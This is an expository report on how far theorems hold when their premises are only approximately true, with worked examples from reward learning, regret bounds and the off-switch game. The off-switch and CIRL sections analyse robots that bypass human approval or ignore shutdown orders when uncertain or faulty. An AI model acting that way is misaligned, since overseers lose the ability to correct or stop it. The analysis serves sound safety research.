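# How to state how far a theorem's conclusions survive when its assumptions hold only approximately

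## From exact theorems to approximate systems

A theorem has the form "if P, then Q," where P is a set of conditions and Q is a conclusion. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, researchers prove theorems about idealized agents, and the conditions are usually exact. One theorem assumes an agent that always picks the best available action, and another assumes a machine whose goal matches a person's goal perfectly. Trained systems meet such conditions approximately at best, and "if P, then Q" implies nothing about cases where P is only nearly true. Working out how much of Q still holds in those cases takes separate mathematics, which control engineers, numerical analysts and statisticians have long done routinely. In this report, a *premise* is a condition that a theorem assumes, and a *departure* from the premise is the distance between a real system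 and that condition, in some stated measure.

### Duhem's criterion and Hadamard's particle

In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a mathematical deduction is no use to a physicist if it shows only that when one proposition is exactly true, another is exactly true as well. The physicist also needs a proof that the second "remains approximately exact when the first is only approximately true" (English translation quoted in Fletcher 2020, *The Principle of Stability*).

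Duhem's reason was that a measurement does not pick out one exact value. In an equation, 10 degrees, 9.99 degrees and 10.01 degrees are three different inputs, but a coarse enough thermometer gives the same reading for all three. A measured starting point therefore corresponds to a bundle of exact ones, and the deduction turns that bundle into a bundle of results. The physicist can use the deduction if those results are too close together for the instruments to distinguish.

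One of Duhem's examples is the melting point of ice, which falls by roughly 0.0075 degrees for each extra atmosphere of pressure. Someone with a pressure gauge accurate to one atmosphere can predict the melting point to within a hundredth of a degree, while a gauge accurate only to ten atmospheres leaves an uncertainty of several hundredths. In this example, a more accurate gauge reduces the uncertainty.

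Duhem took his counterexample from an 1898 paper by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In it, a particle slides without friction or any outside force over a surface shaped like a bull's forehead, with the horns and ears stretched out to infinity. The surface curves like a saddle everywhere. Given an exact starting point and direction, the surface's geometry determines the particle's whole path, including whether it stays within a finite distance forever or eventually runs off along a horn or an ear.

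Now suppose that the exact path circles the right horn forever. Every patch around the starting point and direction, however small, contains other starts from which the particle circles the horn for a while and then leaves for good, along any horn or ear we choose. Measuring the start more precisely does not remove these paths. It only makes them circle the horn more times before they leave, according to the passage from Duhem reprinted in Guillaume (2011), *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*.

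If the exact path escapes, however, all sufficiently close paths escape too. Ghys explains why in *Géodésiques sur les surfaces à courbure négative*, using a simpler surface shaped like a pair of trousers whose three openings flare out to infinity. A particle that enters a flare never comes back, and a near neighbour of an escaping path enters the same flare, so it also escapes. The conclusion "it escapes" therefore survives small errors in the starting conditions, while "it stays" does not, even though both answer the same question about the same surface. For theorems, the corresponding labels are *structurally stable result*, where the conclusion keeps its qualitative form under all sufficiently small departures from the premises, and *knife-edge result*, where arbitrarily small departures can destroy it.

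Duhem suspected that the solar system might have the same problem. If arbitrarily small changes in the planets' current positions and velocities determine whether they all stay near the sun forever, then astronomers could never use a proof that they all stay.

In the longer passage that Guillaume reprints, Duhem adds that the physicist must put limits on both approximations and say how large an error in the result goes with a given error in the data. This requires a *quantitative bound*, an explicit formula for how badly the conclusion can fail given the size of the departure from the assumptions. Such a bound is much harder to prove than survival, and a proof that the conclusion survives "for small enough error" does not provide one.

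### The principle of stability

Fletcher turns Duhem's criterion into a general rule about inference, the *principle of stability*. Under this principle, inferring that a real system has a property because a model of it does is justified only if all sufficiently similar models also have the property. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the inference can still fail for other reasons, for instance because the model was a poor one from the start.

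Fletcher argues from three premises. A modeller may infer only what every adequate model of the phenomenon supports. Models count as similar when the phenomena they represent are similar. Measurement and representation are always somewhat imprecise, so a justified conclusion must also hold for phenomena close to the one being modelled. Those phenomena have similar models, any of which could have served equally well, so the conclusion must hold in all of them. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Fletcher concedes looks more like a generalization from experience than a commitment built into modelling. Counting seems to be an exception, since a litter of six rabbits is exactly six. Fletcher replies that "similar" must then mean "identical", which makes the condition trivial to satisfy.

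As that reply shows, the principle has no content until someone specifies a class of models and what makes them "similar", and a different choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose two falling objects have starting speeds that differ by one millimetre per second. After an hour, they are 3.6 metres further apart than they would be with equal speeds. After a year (in an imaginary shaft of unlimited depth) that difference would be about 32 kilometres, and it grows without limit. If paths count as close when they stay close up to some fixed time, a small enough change in starting speed gives a close path, but if they must stay close forever, no change is small enough. Fletcher uses this distinction to explain how Hadamard's particle can pass the standard mathematical test for depending continuously on its starting data and still serve Duhem as an example of hopeless instability. The test covers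 only finite stretches of time, so it doesn't settle whether a path stays bounded forever.

Fletcher concludes, as a corollary, that nobody is ever justified in inferring that a phenomenon fits one model exactly, unless the true model has no close neighbours. Being exactly the right model is an unstable property, because models close to the true one lack it.

### The stability dogma and its correction

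The principle restricts what people may infer, not what can exist, but early work on dynamical systems (mathematical descriptions of how a state changes over time) confused the two. In 1937 the Soviet mathematicians Andronov and Pontrjagin defined "rough" systems. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, trace the modern name to an English translation that Solomon Lefschetz directed in 1949. A system is structurally stable if every system with sufficiently similar laws of motion has the same overall pattern of trajectories, up to a continuous distortion. A frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable, because it swings forever in closed cycles and any friction, however slight, turns those cycles into spirals that end at rest.

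Andronov, Pontrjagin and others went on to accept only structurally stable systems as good models of physical phenomena. John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes named this restriction the *stability dogma* in their 1983 textbook and rejected it. In the passages that Fletcher quotes, they call its logic "faulty" and propose instead that the physically relevant properties of a system are the ones that survive perturbation. A scientist can then keep a model that has some fragile properties and rely on its robust ones. The frictionless pendulum, for example, still gives an excellent estimate of how long one swing takes. Fletcher regards Guckenheimer and Holmes's view as the dominant one now, though not a unanimous one.

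The dogma already faced a mathematical difficulty. Stephen Smale proved in 1966, as Pugh and Peixoto report, that some systems have no structurally stable system near them, so a modeller who kept to the dogma could not even approximate them. Whether a system is structurally stable also depends on the class of systems it is compared with. In Pugh and Peixoto's example, the steady rotation of a sphere is structurally stable among flows that preserve area but unstable among smooth flows in general.

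In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow large. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) objects to treating a lack of structural stability as the equivalent of chaos for errors in a model's equations. Lacking structural stability is a far weaker condition than chaos, because on Andronov and Pontrjagin's definition a single stray trajectory is enough to make a system unstable. A system can also be structurally stable and still chaotic. Ghys describes a theorem that Dmitri Anosov published in 1966, which shows that for a particle sliding on a closed, finite surface of negative curvature, the whole system of paths is structurally stable even though each path is acutely sensitive to its starting state.

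The same correction applies to alignment. If a theorem about perfectly optimal agents turns out to be a knife-edge result, it is still true, and the kind of agent it describes may still be possible. But we can't use it to conclude the same about a trained system that is only nearly optimal.

### Vocabulary

Most of these theorems concern an agent that acts step by step, and one toy example can illustrate most of the definitions. A robot starts in room A of a two-room world, and the other room is B. At each step it either stays or switches rooms. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A.

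This is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *policy*, such as "go to B and stay there", is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, going to B and staying there has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and no policy does better.

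*Regret* is the best achievable value minus the value a policy achieves, where value means expected return. Suppose that whenever the robot is in A, it stays there with probability h and otherwise moves to B for good. Its regret is then 0.9h / (1 − 0.9h), which is about 0.82 for h = 0.5 and about 0.009 for h = 0.01. A policy is *epsilon-optimal* if its regret is at most epsilon, so the policy with h = 0.5 is epsilon-optimal for epsilon = 1 but not for epsilon = 0.5.

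Even this robot has both fragile and robust properties. It never spends a second step in A when h = 0, but has some chance of doing so at every h above 0. It eventually reaches B with probability 1 for every h below 1.

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. For the ice, L is about 0.0075 degrees per atmosphere. For the robot's regret, L is 90 over the range from h = 0 to h = 1, because the curve becomes very steep near h = 1. The resulting bound, regret ≤ 90h, is correct but weak. Regret can never exceed 9 in this example, so for h ≥ 0.1 the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out no possible value. If we know in advance that h is at most 0.1, the constant drops to about 1.09 and the bound becomes informative.

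Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The *modulus of continuity* covers these too. For each δ, it gives the largest change in output that an input change of at most δ can cause. For the square root it is √δ, so an input error of 0.0001 can produce an output error of 0.01, a hundred times larger. This ratio grows as the input error shrinks, though the output error still goes to zero, more slowly than the input error.

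The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). It is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q can change its value greatly. In room A, the divergence of the perfect policy from the hesitant one is −ln(1 − h), or about 0.01 when h = 0.01. The divergence of the hesitant policy from the perfect one is infinite for every h above 0, because the hesitant robot sometimes does what the perfect one never does.

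### Three premises and the order of work

Three exact premises recur in alignment theory. The first is exact optimality, which means h = 0 in the example. No finite number of observations can establish it. For example, a robot with h = 0.001 still has about a 37% chance of leaving A at once in all of 1,000 trials.

Another such assumption is that two objectives, usually a machine's reward function and a person's, are exactly equal. If the two differ by at most 0.01 at each step, then with γ = 0.9 the returns of any given policy differ by at most 0.1. But if the person values the two rooms equally and the machine's reward is 0.01 higher in A, the machine will never leave A. The person loses nothing, but the 0.01 difference alone determines the machine's behaviour. The same departure from equality can therefore affect a theorem about value very differently from a theorem about behaviour.

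*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth lies inside the class of models the learner considers. A learner who allows only for coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time has no correct hypothesis about a fair coin.

Carrying a theorem over to a trained system takes several steps, and their order matters. The theorist first lists every premise, including those the proof uses without stating them, and chooses a measure of departure for each. The theorist then checks whether the conclusion fails under arbitrarily small departures, since there is no point in looking for a bound if it does. For an impossibility result, the matching question is whether the impossibility persists when one demands slightly less. If the conclusion survives, the theorist derives a bound and replaces each "sufficiently small" with an explicit constant. Someone must then measure how nearly trained models meet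 the premises, so that the theorist can put those numbers into the bound and see whether the result is vacuous. Finally, the theorist states which conclusion holds, for which departures, and on what evidence.

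## Listing the premises and choosing how to measure departures from them

### Taking a theorem apart

If a learned reward function equals a person's true one, then an agent that is optimal for the learned reward has zero regret under the true reward. This theorem holds because each policy has the same return under both rewards, so a policy that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other.

The statement contains two premises: the rewards are equal, and the agent is optimal. The definitions contain several more. A reward function assigns a number to a single step, so what the person wants at each step must not depend on how the agent got there. Both returns use the same transition probabilities, so the theorem covers an agent trained in a simulator only if the simulator has the real world's dynamics. Calling an agent "optimal" assumes that a best policy exists. If there is an action for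 every positive whole number n, and action n earns 1 − 1/n, then every action has a better one and no agent can be optimal. The proof also needs returns to be finite so that they can be compared. Bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 guarantee this.

After listing the premises, the theorist looks for the weakest version of each that still makes the proof work. One way is to remove a premise and find the first step of the proof that fails. This proof needs only that every policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also optimal for the true one, which is a much weaker condition than the two rewards being equal. For example, if the learned reward is always twice the true one, the rewards are not equal, but the conclusion still holds.

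Even the person who proved a theorem may have assumed more than the proof needs. In 1937 Mark Kac proved that a function satisfying f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all real x and y must have the form f(x) = cx if f is measurable (a mild regularity condition from integration theory). Some such condition is necessary, because Georg Hamel had found solutions of another form in 1905. But Kac's proof used only the measurability of e^(if), as Reem points out in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (2010). This premise is strictly weaker, since e^(if) stays the same when f jumps by a multiple of 2π. Reem proved the theorem from this weaker premise in any number of dimensions.

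### One bad action in a thousand

"The learned reward is approximately right" has no meaning without a measure of distance, and reasonable measures can give opposite answers. Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 actions. The best has a true reward of 1, the worst has 0, and the other 998 have 0.5. The learned reward is exact on 999 actions but gives the worst one a 2, so its average error across actions is only 0.002 while its largest error is 2. An agent that maximizes the learned reward picks the worst action and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

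The table shows four measures of this one mistake. The columns differ only in how often the worst action appears in the training data, with the other actions equally common. The first two rows measure the error in the reward, and the next two compare the agent's choices with the data. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's choices from the data.

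| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average error on the data | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Divergence | 6.9 | 13.8 | infinite |
| Regret | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the worst-case error is at most e, the agent can underrate the best action by at most e and overrate the action it chooses by at most e, so its regret is at most 2e.

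The bound that average error gives on regret depends on how often each action appears in the data. Suppose the average error is ε and every action has probability at least p in the data. The regret is at most the error on the best action plus the error on the chosen one. Each of these errors has weight at least p in the average, so the regret is at most ε/p. In the first column, this bound is 0.002/0.001 = 2, which is vacuous because regret here can't exceed 1. With the same p, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error of at most 0.0001. If the data never include the worst action, p is zero and there is no bound.

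*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves general results of this kind for Markov decision processes. A low enough expected error on the data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed expected error, however small, there are realistic data distributions where a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with large regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The one-in-a-thousand example suggests why. An agent that picks the worst action 10% of the time, and the other actions in the same proportions as the data, has a divergence of only 0.37 from the data, yet it picks the worst action a hundred times as often.

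These theorems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. McKinney, Duan and colleagues provide some experimental evidence in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They reused learned reward models to train new, randomly initialized policies in small tabular problems and continuous control tasks, and demonstrated failures that evaluations of the original agent can miss.

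Total variation connects the two kinds of measure. The average error on the agent's own choices is at most the average error on the data plus the total variation times the worst-case error. In the first column this gives 0.002 + 0.999 × 2 = 2, which equals the error on the action the agent picks. Total variation is almost the same whether the agent's action is rare in the data or absent from it, but the divergence is infinite if the agent ever takes an absent action.

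Some conclusions need a measure that treats moving probability a short distance as a small departure. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. An example in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) is the distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 1 + sin(2πnx), a uniform distribution with n ripples. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every n, but its Wasserstein distance is 1/(2πn), or about 0.0016 for n = 100. For that n, the ripples can change the probability of a set by as much as about 0.32, but they change the average of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most about 0.0016L.

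*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects inequalities between such distances, many of which hold in only one direction. On a bounded space, small total variation implies small Wasserstein distance, but the converse fails, as the ripples show. So a measurement in one distance helps a theorem stated in another only if an inequality bounds the theorem's distance in terms of the measured one.

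### Ignoring differences that cannot change behaviour

Worst-case error has the opposite fault from average error, because it can be large when the error is harmless. The robot from the two-room example earns 1 for each step it begins in room B, with γ = 0.9. Suppose we instead give it a reward of 9 for entering B, −9 for leaving, and 0 for staying in either room. Going from A to B and staying there was worth 9 under the original rewards. The new rewards give that 9 on entry, so every policy that starts in A has the same return as before. Yet the reward for leaving B has changed from 1 to −9, an error of 10.

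This change is an example of *potential shaping*, which attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 in B and 0 in A. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is just as harmless, and so is shifting reward among the possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes.

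Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built a family of distances on this fact. The computation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard representative, so that all those that differ only by shaping and shifting become identical. One method takes any fixed policy with value function V and replaces R by the expected value of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next state.
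2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero, to remove differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on the true return that can be lost by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss is at most U·d times the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns, for some constant U. There is always such a switch that loses at least L·d times that gap, for some positive constant L. Any other distance with both bounds is within constant factors of d.

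If we treat the 1,000 actions as options the agent chooses among repeatedly in one state, the first step can subtract the average reward. If we measure size and distance by the square root of the sum of squares, the true and learned rewards are 1.70 apart out of a maximum of 2, which is a much better warning than an average error of 0.002. But if the true rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same mistake would give a distance of only 0.22, because one wrong entry counts for less among many varied ones. The regret would still be the full range, so U must be at least 4.6, or at least 144 with a million actions.

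This example shows why an audit should cover premises that look like technicalities. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but with this way of measuring size, no single U works for every finite number of states and actions. Measuring size and distance by the largest entry instead gives a distance of 2 in all three cases. Assuming that every state is reachable loses no generality, since we can delete the unreachable ones. The definition of a harmless shift also has an unstated premise, because it depends on the transition probabilities. Two rewards at distance zero in a simulator can therefore disagree in an environment with different dynamics.

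Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. One of their distances correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores the dynamics. They then estimated distances by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. For two rewards that differed only by potential shaping, the estimate was about 0.90 although the true distance is 0, probably because sampling noise could only add to the total. For a reward and its exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, but using 0.90 in the regret bound would allow for a loss that could not occur.

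### Satisfying a condition approximately

All these reward distances are measured from a known target, the true reward. Often no such target is available, and we can measure only how badly a condition fails. A condition can nearly hold even when no exact solution is nearby. The only solution of x/(1 + x²) = 0 is x = 0, but at x = 1,000 the left side is still only about 0.001. The equation e^(−x) = 0 nearly holds at x = 20, although it has no solution.

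A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" applies to any object that satisfies P exactly. If a system lies near such an object, we can ask how much Q changes over the distance between them. But a system that violates P only slightly may have no such object nearby.

In 1940 Stanislaw Ulam asked when a function that almost preserves an operation, such as addition, must be close to one that preserves it exactly. Donald Hyers gave a partial answer the next year. A function a is *additive* if a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y) for all x and y. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* states Hyers's theorem for functions between Banach spaces. For a function f of a real number, the theorem is that if |f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε for all x and y, then exactly one additive function a satisfies |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ ε for all x. The proof constructs a from f by repeated doubling.

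1. Set y = x in the assumption and divide by 2. This gives |f(2x)/2 − f(x)| ≤ ε/2.
2. Replace x by 2ⁿx and divide by 2ⁿ. The numbers f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ and f(2ⁿ⁺¹x)/2ⁿ⁺¹ therefore differ by at most ε/2ⁿ⁺¹.
3. These differences shrink geometrically, so f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converges as n grows. Call the limit a(x). The sequence starts at f(x) and moves by at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε in total, so |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ ε.
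4. Replace x and y in the assumption by 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy, and divide by 2ⁿ. The right side becomes ε/2ⁿ, which goes to zero, so a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y).
5. Suppose b is another additive function within ε of f. Then a and b differ by at most 2ε everywhere, including at nx. But additivity makes their difference at nx exactly n times their difference at x, so |a(x) − b(x)| ≤ 2ε/n for every n. Hence a = b.

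The constant cannot be improved. If f(x) = ε for every x, the assumption holds and a is zero, exactly ε away.

Step 3 of the proof requires a sum to converge and a limit to exist. The sum still converges if the permitted error grows slowly with x and y. Themistocles Rassias proved a version that allows an error of up to θ(|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ), where 0 ≤ p < 1. The additive function then lies within a constant times |x|ᵖ of f.

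The result fails at p = 1, where the permitted error is proportional to the inputs. The function f(x) = θx·log₂|x|, with f(0) = 0, meets the assumption for every θ > 0. But f(2ⁿ)/2ⁿ = θn grows without limit, while a(2ⁿ)/2ⁿ equals a(1) for every additive a, so |f(x) − a(x)|/|x| is unbounded for every additive a. A nearly additive function is therefore near an additive one if we measure both the error in additivity and the distance between the functions absolutely, but not necessarily if we measure both relative to the size of the inputs.

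### When "almost" implies "near"

Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" Implies "Near"*, proved a much more general result that restricts where the approximate solutions can lie. Fajardo and Keisler state it in *Neoclosed Forcing* (2004) for conditions built from continuous functions and closed sets, such as equations and non-strict inequalities. The restriction is to a compact set, which for ordinary lists of numbers means one that is bounded and contains its limits. For any compact set and any distance ε > 0, there is a relaxed version of the condition such that every point in the set that meets the relaxed version lies within ε of a point that meets the original condition exactly.

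For a single equation g(x) = 0 with g continuous, suppose the claim fails for some ε > 0. Then for every n there is a point xₙ in the compact set with |g(xₙ)| ≤ 1/n that is more than ε from every solution. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a point x in the set. By continuity, g(x) = 0, so points of the subsequence come within ε of a solution, which is a contradiction. The point x = 1,000 in the earlier example shows how the claim can fail without compactness, since the near-solutions there tend to infinity.

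The argument gives no formula for how small g must be. For x² = 0, the distance can be as large as the square root of the error, and for other equations it can be far larger. Anderson gives an example where one can strengthen the theorem to relate the two quantities.

In a finite Markov decision process, the policies that depend only on the current state form a compact set, and regret is continuous in the policy, so every such policy with small enough regret is close to an optimal one. How small the regret must be depends on the environment. If there are two actions with rewards 1 and 1 − g, always choosing the second has a regret of only g, but this policy is as far as possible from the optimal one in total variation. Since g can be arbitrarily small, no single regret threshold works for all environments.

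The same failure occurs in a well-known problem about matrices. Two matrices *commute* if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The problem is whether two unitary matrices (those that preserve the length of complex vectors) that almost commute must be near two that commute exactly. For any fixed size, the answer is yes by Anderson's theorem, because the unitary matrices of that size form a compact set. If one tolerance has to work for all sizes, the answer is no. Willett (2024), in *Conditional representation stability, classification of ∗-homomorphisms, and relative eta invariants*, stresses that the order in which the size and the tolerance are chosen is crucial.

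Dan Voiculescu found the counterexample, a pair of n × n matrices, in 1983. The matrix S moves every coordinate one place around a cycle, and Ω multiplies successive coordinates by 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, where ζ is the complex number that represents 1/n of a full turn. Lubotzky and Salomon (2026) show in *ℤ² is flexibly stable in the operator norm* that SΩ = ζΩS, so the two products differ by |ζ − 1| in the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. This difference is about 0.006 for n = 1,000 and goes to zero as n grows.

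No commuting pair is close to S and Ω, because of how the determinant changes along the straight line from SΩ to ΩS. Each matrix on this line is SΩ times a complex number, and that number makes 1/n of a turn around zero along the way. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a number multiplies its determinant by the nth power of that number, so the determinant makes one full turn. For a commuting pair, the determinant stays constant and makes no turns. The number of turns is always whole, and small changes to the matrices cannot alter it. All these pairs S and Ω are therefore at least some fixed distance from every commuting pair, however nearly S and Ω commute.

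The answer depends on the class of matrices and on the norm. According to *Almost Commuting Orthogonal Matrices* (2013), Huaxin Lin proved that almost commuting pairs of self-adjoint matrices with operator norm at most 1 are always near commuting ones, with a single tolerance that works for every n. For unitary matrices, the implication holds if we replace the operator norm with a root-mean-square average, according to Willett. In the operator norm, it holds whenever the number of turns is zero, and *On almost commuting unitary matrices* (2025) gives explicit bounds on the distance for that case. Lubotzky and Salomon showed that enlarging the matrices also removes the obstruction, since every almost commuting pair is close to the corner blocks of a slightly larger commuting pair, and the relative increase in size goes to zero as the original pair comes closer to commuting.

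## Checking whether a conclusion collapses under a small change

### The knife-edge test

Once we can measure how far a system departs from each premise, we can test whether a theorem "if P, then Q" is structurally stable. Let P(δ) be the set of systems whose departure from P is at most δ. The theorem is structurally stable if, for some δ > 0, Q holds for every system in P(δ). Otherwise, it is a knife-edge result.

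In practice, the search for a violation goes like this:

1. Take a system that meets every premise exactly, and change one premise by an amount δ.
2. Work out the quantity that decides Q. Often Q says that one option beats another, so the quantity is the difference D(δ) between their values.
3. Look at D(0). If it is positive and D is continuous, Q survives small changes of this kind. If D(0) is zero, the sign of D just above zero decides the matter.
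4. Repeat this for the other premises, and then for several together, because the tolerance for one departure can depend on the size of another.

One family of counterexamples with δ arbitrarily close to 0 proves that the result is a knife-edge. A search that finds no such family doesn't rule this out, because P(δ) also contains systems that nobody tried.

### "Almost all" and "stable" are different

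A conclusion can hold only at isolated points, for almost all cases, or on an *open set*, which contains everything close enough to each of its members. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero, which does not make the conclusion robust.

Suppose two lights flash together once, and afterwards one flashes every second and the other every r seconds. They will flash together again if r is a ratio of whole numbers, and otherwise never. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the conclusion "they never flash together again" is true for almost all r. But every irrational number has ratios of whole numbers arbitrarily close to it, so wherever the conclusion holds, an arbitrarily small change in r can make it false. With r = √2 the lights never flash together again, but with r = 1.4142, which differs by less than 0.00002, they flash together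 after 7,071 seconds, or just under two hours.

Conversely, a dart inside the bull's-eye stays inside if we nudge it slightly, even though the bull's-eye is a small part of the board.

A weaker conclusion sometimes survives a small change in r. "The lights do not coincide within the next hour" is stable at √2, because only finitely many nearby values of r make them coincide that soon.

### The off-switch game

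*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off, which has a utility of 0.

"The Off-Switch Game" assumes in its main theorem that the person is perfectly rational, so they allow the robot's action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting for the person's decision is then never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad, because the person will stop it only if it is bad.

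To test the rationality premise, suppose the action is worth −10 with probability q, which is below one half, and +10 otherwise. The person misjudges it with probability e, whichever it is. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability (1 − q)(1 − e) and a bad one with probability qe, so the expected value is

10(1 − q)(1 − e) − 10qe = 10(1 − q − e).

Acting at once is worth 10(1 − 2q), which is more than the 0 from switching off. Waiting is worth 10(q − e) more than acting at once, so the robot waits if e is below q and bypasses the person if e is above q.

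| Chance the action is bad (q) | Person's error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 | 7.5 | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | 5 | acts |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | waits |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 9.4 | acts |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | indifferent |
| 0 | 0.001 | 10 | 9.99 | acts |

For any fixed q above 0, the conclusion holds under small error rates. Its breakdown value, the smallest error rate at which it can fail, is e = q, which falls to 0 as the robot becomes certain. At q = 0 the result is a knife-edge. This agrees with a corollary in the paper that if the robot is certain of the person's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

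If the person is perfectly rational, the robot strictly prefers waiting at every value of q except 0. But no single error rate above 0 preserves that preference at all those values. A reviewer who checks one value of q at a time would find the theorem stable at almost every value and could miss this.

In the last row the robot gains only 0.01 by bypassing the person, so a conclusion about value would survive, but the conclusion about behaviour fails completely. Adding a penalty c for bypassing the person could repair this. The robot would then wait whenever e is below q + c/10, so a penalty of 0.5 would give even a robot that is certain a tolerance of 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such a penalty as a possible extension but leave it out of their model.

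People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper covers this with a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

σ²S − |μ|C,

where S is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with U, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Take μ = 10, β = 5 and σ = 1. S can't exceed 1/(4β) = 0.05, so the first term is at most 0.05. C is about 0.12, so the second term is about 1.2, and the robot acts without asking. As σ goes to zero, the first term vanishes and the second does not, so the tolerance disappears here too.

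*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the normal distribution and this formula for human error as unrealistic. The two-outcome example does not depend on either. The same pattern appears in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which proves that a robot never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational, and that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot keeps the switch only if the robot is uncertain.

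Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would widen the tolerance but lower the payoff. If q is really 0.01 and designers make the robot believe it is 0.2, then with e = 0.05 the robot waits and earns 9.4 when it could have earned 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find that value is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence.

### Carey's reply

So far the person has made mistakes and the robot's q has been correct. Now suppose the true q is 0.3, but the robot uses a faulty model and estimates it at 0.01. With e = 0.05, the robot acts at once and the person gets 4 on average, although waiting would have given 6.5.

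*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a series of games around faults like this one. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting behind the off-switch game, a robot maximizes a person's reward function without knowing what it is. In the first game, only the person knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ and the other is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error in its reward function and evaluates the first action as 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever the person orders, because it seems to be worth at least 2.

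When θ is also 1, which happens in 5% of all cases, the person loses 50. Those cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and the others can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty robot calculates a better expected result from ignoring it.

A sign error is a large departure when measured by worst-case error, since it changes a reward by 104. But we could also measure the departure by the probability p that the robot is faulty. Working robots that follow correct orders earn 1.5 on average, and faulty ones earn −24, so the overall average is 1.5 − 25.5p. This is positive when p is below about 6%, so the conclusion "the person gains on average" still holds when faults are rare. If the bad outcome is −5,000, however, the threshold drops to about 0.06%. The conclusion "the robot obeys a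 shutdown order" fails for every faulty robot, however rare they are.

Carey is right to care most about that last conclusion, because people want a shutdown button for when other safeguards have failed. A guarantee that requires a correct prior and reward function fails when they need it. In Carey's game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order restores an average of 0.9, because working robots earn 1 and faulty ones shut down for 0. But if the robot can take a route where the button isn't available, a faulty robot takes that route and the average is negative again.

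One proposed remedy is to give the robot, when it shuts down, as much reward as it expected from carrying on. Carey shows that the robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but not if avoiding it would slightly increase its reward, so here too the conclusion flips at a single point, where avoiding the button has no effect on reward. Carey proposes aiming for a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors.

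### Replacing optimality with a weaker premise

A series of theorems about power began with optimal agents and then replaced optimality with weaker premises.

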